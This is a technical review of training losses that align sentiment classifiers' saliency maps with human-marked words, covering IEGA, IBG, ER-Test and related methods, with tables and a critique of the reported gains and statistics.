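| Classifier and dataset | No marks | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
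| BERT-SPC, Lap14 | 7.24 | 15.04 | 21.90 |
| BERT-SPC, Res14 | 7.95 | 11.13 | 20.47 |
| BERT-SPC, Res15 | 6.50 | 8.26 | 11.98 |
| BERT-SPC, Res16 | 3.82 | 10.48 | 15.87 |
| RGAT-BERT, Lap14 | 5.28 | 13.58 | 16.49 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res14 | 12.70 | 15.67 | 16.25 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res15 | 8.06 | 16.07 | 23.50 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res16 | 8.31 | 12.71 | 13.60 |

Before the correction, BERT-SPC's accuracy on Res16 fell by less than four points without the five words its saliency map ranked as most important. After the correction, it fell by 10 to 16 points, so the classifier or its saliency map had changed.

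It is harder to say what changed, because these comparisons are between different networks. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models that each add up four inputs, one with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both explanations are perfect, since the scores are the inputs' actual contributions. When the inputs are removed one by one, most important first, the average drop in output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

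Gradient correction encourages this kind of concentration. A higher AOPC may therefore mean that the corrected classifier depends on fewer words, which could be useful, but that its saliency map is no more faithful than before. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling AOPC by the lowest and highest values possible for each model and input, even when two models differ only in their random seed. On three sentiment datasets with longer texts, rescaling mostly preserved the ranking of models when the most salient words were removed first. It mattered more on short texts, which is relevant here because the inputs are single review sentences.

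### A few more correct labels

The correction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points and macro-F1 by 0.1 to 8.7 points. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for positive, negative and neutral, so each label counts equally however rare it is. The middle column below gives the accuracy gains as numbers of test items, based on the test-set sizes of 436 to 864 aspects in *Latent Opinions Transfer Network*.

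| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy gain (points) | Extra items right (approx.) | Macro-F1 gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-SPC, Lap14 | 1.21 | 6 | 0.09 |
| BERT-SPC, Res14 | 1.28 | 11 | 4.84 |
| BERT-SPC, Res15 | 0.38 | 2 | 2.95 |
| BERT-SPC, Res16 | 0.54 | 2 | 6.37 |
| RGAT-BERT, Lap14 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.46 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res14 | 0.72 | 6 | 1.80 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res15 | 1.16 | 5 | 3.13 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res16 | 0.98 | 4 | 8.68 |

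A new random seed can produce a gain of two items out of more than 400. All eight differences are gains, which would rarely happen by chance, but a weak baseline would also produce that pattern. Cheng and colleagues also don't state which annotation budget they used for these results. If they marked every training example, we can't infer from the accuracy gains what a few marked examples can do.

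The F1 gains look much larger, but neutral items probably account for most of them. *Boundary-Driven Table-Filling* lists only 25 neutral cases in the Res15 test set and 29 in Res16. A classifier that never outputs "neutral" has an F1 of zero for that label, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 66.7 even if it labels every other item correctly. Uncorrected BERT-SPC scored 56.44 on Res15 and 56.23 on Res16, and may have missed nearly all the neutral items.

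With so few neutral items, a handful of them can change macro-F1 a lot. In an invented example with 29 neutral items, a classifier that outputs "neutral" seven times and is right four times has an F1 for that label of 2 × 4 / (29 + 7) = 0.22. If it instead outputs "neutral" 13 times and is right ten times, its F1 is 2 × 10 / (29 + 13) = 0.48. The six additional correct items raise macro-F1 by 8.5 points and accuracy by only 1.3, which is close to what RGAT-BERT gained on Res16.

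### Rewritten reviews

If the correction teaches a classifier to use the right opinion words, it should help most where other opinions in the sentence are misleading. Cheng and colleagues tested BERT-SPC on two of the rewrites that Xing and colleagues had devised. AddDiff appends new aspects, and RevNon reverses the opinions on the other aspects. They used the versions that Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) distribute in the testing toolkit *TextFlint*.

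| Dataset | AddDiff, plain | AddDiff, corrected | RevNon, plain | RevNon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap14 | 45.21 | 48.74 | 50.20 | 52.47 |
| Res14 | 64.84 | 67.10 | 62.44 | 66.03 |
| Res15 | 46.38 | 53.26 | 56.58 | 58.00 |
| Res16 | 43.04 | 52.19 | 56.95 | 59.07 |

Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 9.2 points on AddDiff and by 1.4 to 3.6 on RevNon, which are larger gains than those on the original reviews. Macro-F1 also rose in every case, including from 41.61 to 58.16 for RevNon on Res14. That increase is hard to trust because 41.61 is also the uncorrected figure for Lap14, so one of the two may be a copying error.

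The uncorrected classifier was surprisingly bad at AddDiff. Even the corrected one scored only 48.74% on laptops and 67.10% on restaurants, whereas Xing and colleagues measured 71.00% and 79.20% for plain BERT, and Gui and colleagues measured 81.58% on restaurants. The comparison is rough because the groups' training data and selection of test sentences differ somewhat, but a gap of 12 to 22 points is large. The correction may have partly repaired a weakness that is less severe in other groups' BERT classifiers.

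Cheng and colleagues did not report results for the third rewrite, RevTgt, which reverses the opinion on the target aspect. It is the hardest and most direct test of whether a classifier follows the marked words. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a BERT model that takes the aspect as input fell from 90.32% to 62.59% on restaurant reviews rewritten this way.

The same marks can improve robustness without a loss term on gradients. Xing and colleagues used the opinion words from Fan's group to find which words to reverse, then added the rewritten sentences to the training data. The share of reviews that BERT got right along with all their variants rose by about 15 points on laptops, to 65.67%, and by 20 points on restaurants, to 74.82%. These gains are inflated because the same rules generated the training and test rewrites, but the method is still worth considering for anyone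 who has paid for the marks.

### The baseline a year later

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues published IBG ("information bottleneck-based gradient") and tested it on the same four datasets. One of their baselines was again a plain BERT-SPC, trained without marks and explained with gradient times input. The table compares it with the 2023 results. The IEGA figures for post-hoc accuracy and AOPC are for a 10% budget, and the brackets show the change from the 2023 plain classifier.

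| Measure and dataset | Plain, 2023 | IEGA, 2023 | Plain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Lap14 | 81.07 | 82.28 (+1.21) | 81.80 (+0.73) |
| Accuracy, Res14 | 89.34 | 90.62 (+1.28) | 90.47 (+1.13) |
| Accuracy, Res15 | 85.02 | 85.40 (+0.38) | 88.02 (+3.00) |
| Accuracy, Res16 | 88.02 | 88.56 (+0.54) | 90.45 (+2.43) |
| Macro-F1, Lap14 | 62.84 | 62.93 (+0.09) | 56.31 (−6.53) |
| Macro-F1, Res14 | 67.91 | 72.75 (+4.84) | 72.01 (+4.10) |
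| Macro-F1, Res15 | 56.44 | 59.39 (+2.95) | 61.73 (+5.29) |
| Macro-F1, Res16 | 56.23 | 62.60 (+6.37) | 70.32 (+14.09) |
| Post-hoc accuracy, Lap14 | 33.70 | 42.18 (+8.48) | 67.02 (+33.32) |
| Post-hoc accuracy, Res14 | 56.87 | 69.18 (+12.31) | 62.71 (+5.84) |
| Post-hoc accuracy, Res15 | 64.84 | 70.78 (+5.94) | 76.73 (+11.89) |
| Post-hoc accuracy, Res16 | 65.44 | 75.49 (+10.05) | 79.17 (+13.73) |
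| AOPC, Lap14 | 7.24 | 15.04 (+7.80) | 11.13 (+3.89) |
| AOPC, Res14 | 7.95 | 11.13 (+3.18) | 9.88 (+1.93) |
| AOPC, Res15 | 6.50 | 8.26 (+1.76) | 10.60 (+4.10) |
| AOPC, Res16 | 3.82 | 10.48 (+6.66) | 10.53 (+6.71) |

On Res15 and Res16, retraining the plain classifier improved all four measures more than the correction did. On Res14, the corrected classifier was ahead on all four, though by only 0.15 points in accuracy. On laptop reviews, the retrained plain classifier had much higher post-hoc accuracy but much lower macro-F1.

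Even in the post-hoc results with every training example marked, the corrected BERT-SPC of 2023 is behind the plain one of 2024 on Lap14 and Res15, and ahead by less than a point on Res16. Its AOPC is higher on all four datasets, so AOPC is the saliency result that holds up best against the new baseline, though the problem with comparing AOPC between networks still applies.

One possible explanation is the learning rate for fine-tuning BERT, which Cheng and colleagues lowered from 2e-5 in 2023 to 1e-5 in 2024. Random seeds or when training stopped could also matter. To measure post-hoc accuracy, the 2023 paper describes using only the top words as input, whereas the 2024 paper describes masking the other words. This difference might explain some of the 33-point jump on laptops, but it can't affect accuracy or macro-F1.

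The correction could still help a well-trained baseline, but Cheng and colleagues did not retrain IEGA with the 2024 settings. They copied its 2023 results into the new comparison, with some errors. The row for RGAT-BERT with IEGA repeats the accuracy and macro-F1 of the uncorrected RGAT-BERT, so its macro-F1 on Res16 appears as 67.34 instead of 76.02. The Res14 macro-F1 figures for two other BERT classifiers also differ between the papers, apparently because they were shifted by one row.

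The 2024 comparison also includes GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model now several generations old, working from a written prompt. It reached 90.54% accuracy on Res15 and 93.63% on Res16, higher than either IEGA classifier, but its macro-F1 on laptops was only 44.60.

### Getting there without marks

IBG is meant to improve the map without human marks. Cheng and colleagues noticed that a few of the 768 numbers in BERT's embeddings matter far more than the rest. On Res14, for example, number 401 was among the 100 most important for 89% of the items. IBG therefore adds a small layer after the embeddings. This layer compresses each embedding x into a short vector x̂, which worked best with 10 or 20 numbers. A matrix W then expands x̂ back to full size, and the rest of BERT receives x + Wx̂.

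The training loss is L = L_c + β · KL(p(x̂ | x) ‖ N(0, I)), where L_c is the classification loss. The second term grows as x̂ carries more information about the word, and β sets its weight. Information that helps predict the label lowers L_c, so the layer should keep that and drop the rest. The labels provide the guidance that the marks provide in IEGA. But the original embedding x still reaches the rest of BERT in full, so the bottleneck restricts only what the new layer adds. A word's saliency is the average of two gradient-times-input scores, one for x and one for x̂.

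Compared with the same paper's plain BERT-SPC, IBG raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, macro-F1 by 4.3 to 16.6 and post-hoc accuracy by 4.2 to 21.5. Its post-hoc accuracy, between 75.16 and 84.24, is higher on every dataset than that of BERT-SPC with IEGA and all the marks. When the information penalty was removed but the extra layer kept, macro-F1 fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, and AOPC stayed the same or rose on three datasets. Most of the improvement seems to come from the extra layer and its scores. Cheng and colleagues did not report hit rate or reciprocal rank for IBG, so it is unclear whether its maps agree better with the words that people marked.

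## What other training losses make a model follow human marks?

IEGA's loss does not depend on how saliency is divided among the marked words or on whether those words support the right label. Other losses are stricter or more lenient on these points, and some train attention weights or a separate word-marking output instead of gradients.

In the example sentence "food was fresh and superb", the aspect is the food, and an annotator has marked "fresh" and "superb". Here are three invented saliency maps for it. A minus sign means the word lowers the score for "positive". The absolute values in each column add up to 1, so each is that word's share of the total saliency.

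| Word | Marked | Start | Flat | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | no | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| was | no | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| fresh | yes | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| and | no | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| superb | yes | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

"Start" is an uncorrected classifier, and the other two are possible results of training it. The methods below compute word scores differently, but using the same numbers for all of them makes the penalties easier to compare.

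### Shrinking the gradients of irrelevant words

Ross and colleagues need the opposite kind of mark, one that says which parts of the input should not matter. Their penalty is

L_R = Σᵢ rᵢ ‖∇ Σ_c log p_c‖²,

where rᵢ is 1 for an irrelevant word and 0 for any other, the gradient is with respect to that word's embedding, and the inner sum runs over all the labels. If someone marks "was" and "and" as irrelevant, the start map has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and "food" keeps the highest score. Counting every unmarked word as irrelevant raises the penalty to 0.18, of which "food" accounts for 0.16.

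Summing over the labels lets the penalty correct a confident classifier. With two labels and a single logit z, the gradient inside the penalty is (1 − 2p)∇z, where p is the probability of "positive". This gradient stays large when the classifier is confident, whereas the gradient of the classification loss approaches zero. However, (1 − 2p)∇z is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty does not correct an undecided classifier.

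Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 55% of the test pictures right. After training with a penalty on the patch pixels, it got about 96% right, as did the same network on digits without patches. They chose the penalty's weight by matching the sizes of the two losses, because a network that used the patches would also score well on validation pictures that had them. A weight ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger one reduced the network to guessing.

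The patch is an ideal case because it is clearly irrelevant. Words in a text are rarely so clearly irrelevant, and Ross and colleagues did not test human marks on text. *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) argues that even a stop word such as "the" is seldom completely irrelevant, while it is fairly easy to point out words that support a label. The penalty also does not raise the saliency of the marked words. It would be zero for a network with no gradients anywhere, so the classification loss alone has to make the network use "fresh" and "superb".

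*Right for Better Reasons* raises a more general objection, that input gradients only approximate a model's decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction.

### Requiring only a positive gradient

The loss that Ghaeini and colleagues propose is very lenient. For each marked word they add up the entries of its gradient, and they penalise the sum only if it is negative:

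L_H = Σᵢ yᵢ max(0, −Σₖ gᵢₖ),

where yᵢ is 1 for a marked word and g is the gradient of the model's output for the correct label. This shape is called a hinge, because the penalty is flat on one side of zero and rises in a straight line on the other. In the start map only "fresh" is negative, so the penalty is 0.10. As soon as "fresh" reaches +0.001 the penalty is zero, even if "food" still has by far the highest score.

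The sum of the gradient entries is also an odd measure of support. It is how much the output would change, per unit, if every number in the embedding rose equally, and that direction has no particular meaning. In the earlier two-parameter classifier, the sum is 1.0 for every word, even "awful", which lowers the logit. A hinge on signed gradient times input would make more sense. It would also fix the case where IEGA made a wrongly negative score for "superb" even more negative, because the hinge would push that score up.

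Ghaeini and colleagues ran an early test of whether training on saliency works for text, using small convolutional networks on tasks other than sentiment. In two datasets, ACE and ERE, the network decided whether a sentence reports an event. In the other two, from the Children's Book Test (CBT), it decided whether a sentence contains the word missing from a query, either a name or a common noun. The marked words were those already annotated as event triggers, such as "attack", in ACE and ERE, and the missing word itself in CBT, so the experiment needed no new annotation. Only positive examples had marks.

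| Dataset | Marked words with a positive gradient (%) | F1 | Drop in true positive rate without the marked words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.6 → 99.3 | 71.3 → 73.0 | 32.6 → 40.9 |
| ERE | 51.6 → 99.8 | 85.8 → 86.6 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| CBT, names | 52.3 → 98.2 | 64.3 → 64.7 | 60.4 → 61.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | 47.8 → 99.1 | 42.8 → 43.1 | 57.4 → 60.4 |

Each cell shows the result without and with the extra loss. Before the correction, the gradient of a marked word was positive about half the time, and afterwards it was almost always positive. The last column is more interesting because it measures behaviour. On ACE, the ordinary network found 77.5% of the positive sentences, and 52.2% when the trigger words were removed. The corrected network fell from 76.1% to 45.0%, so it depended more on the triggers.

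The model's behaviour changes much less than its gradients, though. For names in the Children's Book Test, the share of positive gradients nearly doubled, while the effect of removing the words grew by only 1.4 points. A network can apparently correct the sign of its gradients without relying much more on the words. The F1 gains are also small, although Ghaeini and colleagues found them statistically significant on all four datasets.

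*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* later tested the hinge loss on classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, with marks from a word list. Accuracy went from 84.7% to 84.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Matching a target

Many losses compare the whole saliency map with an ideal one. The usual ideal gives each of the k marked words a share of 1/k and every other word zero. In a sentence of n words, with shares αᵢ and targets tᵢ = yᵢ/k, the common choices are:

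- squared error: (1/n) Σᵢ (αᵢ − tᵢ)²
- absolute error: (1/n) Σᵢ |αᵢ − tᵢ|
- cross-entropy: −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log αᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − αᵢ)]
- KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another: Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ/αᵢ)

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares all four. It also adds the Huber loss, a hybrid of squared and absolute error, but with the paper's settings and scores between 0 and 1, this always equals half the squared error.

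In the example, the target is 0.5 each for "fresh" and "superb". The losses can do damage here because "superb" is arguably the stronger word and "food" may be useful too. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* shows both problems in an event-detection task. The marks came from a list of words that had triggered an event somewhere in the training data. With a squared-error loss, the saliency of the real triggers rose quickly at first, but after about 1,500 training steps it sank back towards the average of all the marked words, many of which were irrelevant in their sentence. Words for the people and things involved in the event, which were useful but unmarked, had low saliency throughout.

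Absolute error is similar to IEGA's loss. If the target for each marked word is 1 instead of 1/k, the absolute error of the shares is (k + 1 − 2A)/n, where A is the total share on marked words. This is the same as IEGA's loss of −A, apart from a constant and the weight. With a target of 1/k, the two losses still push in the same direction until some marked word has a share above 1/k.

KL divergence is related to the −log A alternative in the same way. It equals −log A when one word is marked and adds a penalty for unequal shares when several are. The start map's KL divergence is 1.06, of which 0.92 is −log A and 0.14 is the penalty for the unequal shares of "fresh" and "superb".

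The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, gives formulas for both orders. The reverse version, Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/tᵢ), is infinite whenever an unmarked word has any saliency, because that word's target is zero. A developer has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the strength of the penalty depends on that number. For the start map, the reverse divergence is about 1.6 if the number is 0.01 and about 7.1 if it is a millionth.

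Cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for every marked word. Shares add up to 1, so they can't meet that target when two or more words are marked, and the loss never gets to zero, though its minimum is still at equal shares. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) scale the target to fit the score. They divide the marks by k, the number of marked words, when they train attention weights, which add up to 1, and keep zeros and ones for gradient times input. But a target of 1 for an unnormalised gradient score fixes how large the score should be, which Ross and colleagues wanted to avoid.

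### Ranking marked words first

The order loss in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* drops the target and only requires every marked word to outrank every unmarked one. If m is the highest score among the unmarked words, then

L_O = Σᵢ yᵢ [min(αᵢ/m − 1, 0)]².

In the start map, m is 0.40, the score of "food". "Fresh" contributes (0.10/0.40 − 1)² = 0.56 and "superb" contributes (0.30/0.40 − 1)² = 0.06. Since the formula uses ratios, multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change these contributions. Comparing each marked word only with m also takes less computation than comparing every pair of words.

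The next table gives the penalties for all three maps. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a developer can rescale any loss by changing its weight.

| Loss | Start | Flat | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEGA (−A) | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.97 |
| Squared gradients of unmarked words | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Hinge | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Order | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
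| Absolute error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | 1.06 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

The hinge loss and the order loss are both zero for the flat map, even though its marked words have only slightly more saliency than the others and more than half of the total is still on "food", "was" and "and". Squared error and KL divergence are higher for the peaked map than for the starting map, although almost all of the peaked map's saliency is on marked words, because nearly all the saliency of "fresh" has moved to "superb". Whether that is a fault depends on the sentence. "Superb" alone shows that the reviewer liked the food, but a classifier needs both words in "not good".

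Absolute error did best for sentiment in Joshi and colleagues' out-of-domain tests. Their explanation, a guess made after the fact, is that the order loss gives too weak a signal and most of the target losses are too strict, which could make a model overconfident about individual words in unfamiliar text. If their scores behave like shares, the result is also mildly encouraging for IEGA, whose loss is nearly the same as absolute error.

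They also recommend the order loss for noisy marks, including words marked by mistake. That seems doubtful, because if an annotator had also marked "was", the loss would push it above "food" just as it does "superb". *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* presents the order loss as a remedy for missing marks, since a useful unmarked word can keep a good deal of saliency. For useless marks it uses a separate gate, which applies the penalty to a sentence with probability 1 − A. That probability is 0.60 for the start map and 0.03 for the peaked one. Once the marked words together have enough saliency, training mostly skips the sentence instead of raising the saliency of its weaker marked words.

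### Gradients, attention or a separate output

Most of these losses work with any differentiable word score. Training attention weights takes less compute than training gradients, because BERT already computes the weights when it makes a prediction, and ordinary backpropagation is enough to train them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) takes the attention from the start marker to every other position in BERT's last layer and averages it over the attention heads (the parallel sets of weights in each layer). Training reduces the KL divergence of this average from a target that is uniform over the marked words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a single head with squared error and skips texts without marks. The weakness of both methods is that the last layer's vectors already contain information from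 the whole sentence, so attention to the position of "superb" may bring in information about "food". Ferreira and colleagues found signs that networks exploit this.

The third option is to add a second output that predicts which words a person would mark. It shares the encoder, the main body of the network, with the classifier, and the training loss is

L = −log p(label | text) − log p(marks | text).

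A second output can be trained to predict which words annotators would mark, in the hope that learning to find opinion words also gives the encoder better features for the label. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses such an output in a hate-speech classifier and describes it as direct supervision over which words the model should treat as salient. This description is too strong because nothing in the loss connects the predicted marks with the predicted label. The second output could mark "superb" perfectly while the classifier relies on "food".

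Pruthi and colleagues compared the last two options on sentiment, using the film reviews and rationales that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. With 600 training reviews, the attention loss raised BERT's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while the word-marking output left it at 75.2%. With 1,200 reviews, the attention loss added 2.9 points and the word-marking output added 1.4. Accuracy fell as they removed more marks at random, with a correlation of −0.72, so an arbitrary constraint on attention would not have worked as well as the human marks.

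Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied a cross-entropy loss to last-layer attention in four language models of BERT's size, on 14 versions of six tasks, including film-review sentiment. The average over three runs improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, about as many as expected if the loss made no difference. The amount of data may explain part of the difference from Pruthi and colleagues' results. All the training sets in the 2025 paper had at least 4,000 examples, and the gain that Pruthi and colleagues measured had already halved between 600 and 1,200.

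Every score requires choosing a weight for the extra loss, and there is little guidance on how to do it. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tried nine weights between 0.001 and 10 for a KL loss and kept the one with the best validation F1. This is sensible for a model meant to do well on similar data, but risky when the aim is to remove a shortcut, because of the problem Ross and colleagues had with their grey patches.

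### Cleaner maps without marks

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the observation that most datasets have labels but no rationales. Their method needs only the labels. At each training step it finds the words with the smallest gradients, replaces each of them with the nearest high-gradient word before it, and runs the network on the altered text as well. The loss is

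L = L_c + λ KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)),

where f(X) and f(X̃) are the label probabilities for the original and the altered text. To keep the two similar, the network has to make its output depend less on the replaced words, and their gradients should shrink. The gradients only determine which words to replace, so the method needs no second derivatives.

For an LSTM classifying film reviews, the maps did better on two deletion tests. Removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training loss rewards nearly the same thing as the test.

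The method also slows training, from 47 minutes to about 155 on a standard set of small colour photographs. It needs twice the memory because every batch has an altered copy.

It can't substitute for human marks where the classifier relies on the wrong words. Applied to the start map with three words to replace, it would turn "food was fresh and superb" into "food food food food superb" and train the network to give both texts the same label probabilities. "Fresh" would be replaced because the classifier made little use of it, and "food" would stay because it had the highest score. Training would make the map cleaner but reinforce the classifier's existing mistake.

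## Does the correction make the classifier more accurate?

On reviews from the same source as the training data, the correction barely changes accuracy. Cheng and colleagues gained between 0.4 and 1.3 points, and other groups have mostly found changes of about that size or none. On reviews from other sources, Joshi and colleagues measured gains of one to six points using a related loss function. That is the best evidence that correcting word scores can improve predictions, but it comes from three training runs, and the uncorrected classifier varied a lot between runs.

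### Familiar data and new sources

A test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so it contains the same coincidences. Suppose most reviews in a collection that mention dessert are positive. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever the word "dessert" appears will do well on the test set, and a correction that weakens this association will make some correct predictions wrong. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore stay flat or fall while the classifier gets better at finding opinions. Relying on "dessert" lowers accuracy only on reviews from other sources, where people also complain about dessert.

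Ross and colleagues could show a large gain on handwritten digits because the grey patches didn't help identify the digits in the test pictures. For a sentiment classifier, the closest equivalent is to test accuracy on data from a different source than the training data, called out-of-domain accuracy.

### The ER-Test experiments

Joshi and colleagues built a set of tests called ER-Test to measure this. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts up to 4,096 word pieces, to label snippets of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Every training snippet had a rationale. They then tested the classifier, without further training, on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews.

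The SST rationales cover 46% of the words on average, far more than the one or two opinion words per aspect marked in Cheng and colleagues' data. Kamp and colleagues, who also used the SST rationales, explain that they come from sentiment ratings of every phrase in a sentence. A program selects the smallest phrases whose rating is stronger than that of their parts.

The word scores also differ from IEGA's. Joshi and colleagues multiply each word's gradient times input by 100 and pass the result through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0.02 becomes 0.88, zero becomes 0.5 and −0.02 becomes 0.12. Unlike IEGA's shares, these scores keep the sign and don't have to add up to 1. But they make zero an odd target for unmarked words, because a word with no influence scores 0.5 and the loss can bring that score closer to zero only by making the word count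 against the label.

The table shows the results for gradient times input with the absolute-error loss. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Test | Plain | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SST (same source) | 94.22 ± 0.77 | 94.11 ± 0.38 |
| Amazon | 90.72 ± 1.36 | 92.02 ± 0.25 |
| Yelp | 92.07 ± 2.66 | 94.55 ± 0.30 |
| Long film reviews | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 95.50 ± 1.32 |
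| IMDb film reviews, original | 88.39 ± 2.05 | 91.12 ± 0.59 |
| IMDb film reviews, edited | 85.11 ± 2.72 | 89.82 ± 1.20 |
| Contrast consistency | 73.90 ± 4.64 | 81.48 ± 1.86 |

The last three rows use contrast sets, in which people changed the meaning of film reviews by making small edits. Contrast consistency is the share of reviews that the classifier gets right in both the original and every edited version. Its gain of 7.6 points is the largest in the table, but it provides little information beyond the two rows above it. If mistakes on the originals and the edits were unrelated, the consistency calculated from those two rows would be 75.2% before the correction and 81.8% after it, a gain of 6.6 points.

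ER-Test also includes tweets about flights, generated from templates to check one skill at a time. The biggest change was on tweets whose sentiment a template switches from negative to positive. The plain classifier got 59.73% of these wrong and the corrected one 37.47%. Another table in the paper gives 41.60% for what appears to be the same setting, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the size of this improvement is uncertain. Across the 17 templated tests, the error rate fell on ten, rose on six and stayed the same on one. It rose from 32.20% to 35.00% on tweets that switch from positive to negative and also contain distracting text.

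### How much three runs can show

The average gain of 5.7 points on long film reviews is smaller than the plain classifier's standard deviation of 6.79. Two plain runs at 93.75% and one at 82% would produce this classifier's average and almost the same spread. In that case, the correction would have gained less than two points over a typical plain run, and most of the average gain would come from avoiding one bad run.

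Joshi and colleagues describe the out-of-domain gains with absolute error as significant, citing a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ, and a threshold of 0.05. Applied to the averages and spreads in the table, this test gives p-values between 0.1 and 0.15 for Amazon, Yelp and the long film reviews, and about 0.05 for contrast consistency. The agreement between the rows is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three plain classifiers were presumably used for every row, so one bad run would lower most of the plain column.

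The accuracy results may also depend on when training stopped. Joshi and colleagues stopped each run based on its total validation loss, which includes the correction loss for the corrected classifier but not for the plain one, so the two may have trained for different lengths of time.

The spread across runs fell in every row, for example from 2.66 to 0.30 on Yelp. Three runs are too few to establish this effect, but if it holds up over more runs, it could matter as much as the average, because a developer who trains a single classifier would be less likely to get a bad one.

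### Does the choice of loss matter?

Joshi and colleagues compared six losses from the previous section with gradient times input:

| Loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 73.90 |
| Squared error | 94.29 | 90.58 | 92.17 | 90.00 | 78.07 |
| Absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 81.48 |
| Huber | 94.19 | 90.43 | 92.38 | 91.83 | 75.82 |
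| Cross-entropy | 94.15 | 90.70 | 91.82 | 92.00 | 77.25 |
| KL divergence | 94.62 | 91.63 | 93.55 | 93.00 | 78.28 |
| Order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 69.74 |

On SST, all six corrected classifiers scored within half a point of the plain classifier. They differed more on the other sources, where absolute error did best and the order loss did worse than no correction.

Joshi and colleagues' explanation, mentioned in the previous section, is that the order loss is too lenient and most of the other losses are too strict. They argue that marked words are not all equally important, so a classifier needs some freedom in scoring them. The arithmetic doesn't support this for squared error. With scores between 0 and 1, a word whose score is 0.2 away from its target adds 0.2 to the absolute error but only 0.04 to the squared error. Squared error therefore penalises small deviations less than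 absolute error does, and small deviations are the freedom they say a classifier needs.

A simpler possibility is that the losses had different effective strengths. Joshi and colleagues gave every loss a weight of 1, although the losses differ in scale. The Huber loss, as used here, is squared error at half the weight. Halving the weight changed accuracy on long film reviews by 1.8 points, and on Yelp by 7.6 points (from 82.32% to 89.90%) when a separately trained scoring method called UNIREX supplied the word scores. Some of that is noise between runs, but a fair comparison of losses would tune the weight of each.

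The ranking of the losses also depends on the saliency score and the task. With attention weights in place of gradient times input, all six losses beat the plain classifier on all three other sources, with 93.9% to 94.8% on Yelp and 94.8% to 96.7% on long film reviews. Squared error was no longer a poor choice. In the templated tests with gradient times input, the order loss had the best average. It was also the best loss for judging whether one sentence follows from another, raising F1 on a new source from 46.15 to 55.26. A developer who wants better out-of-domain accuracy on sentiment would probably do well to start with attention, since the result depends less on the choice of loss.

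### More models and more tasks

In a broader test, Kamp and colleagues (November 2025) found that their attention loss helped in about half of 56 combinations of model and task version. The table shows two of the tasks. One is SST, and the other is deciding whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic, such as the minimum wage, after training on other topics. A ratio above 1 means the marks raised the F1 score.

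| Model | Plain F1, SST | Ratio, SST | Plain F1, new topics | Ratio, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.898 | 1.00 | 0.692 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 0.864 | 1.00 | 0.712 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 0.748 | 1.03 | 0.702 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.676 | 1.00 | 0.674 | 0.97 |

On SST, the 95% confidence interval of every ratio includes 1, so the marks had no clear effect. ER-Test also found no effect on SST. Kamp and colleagues did not test their sentiment classifiers on reviews from other sources, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the gains on Amazon and Yelp.

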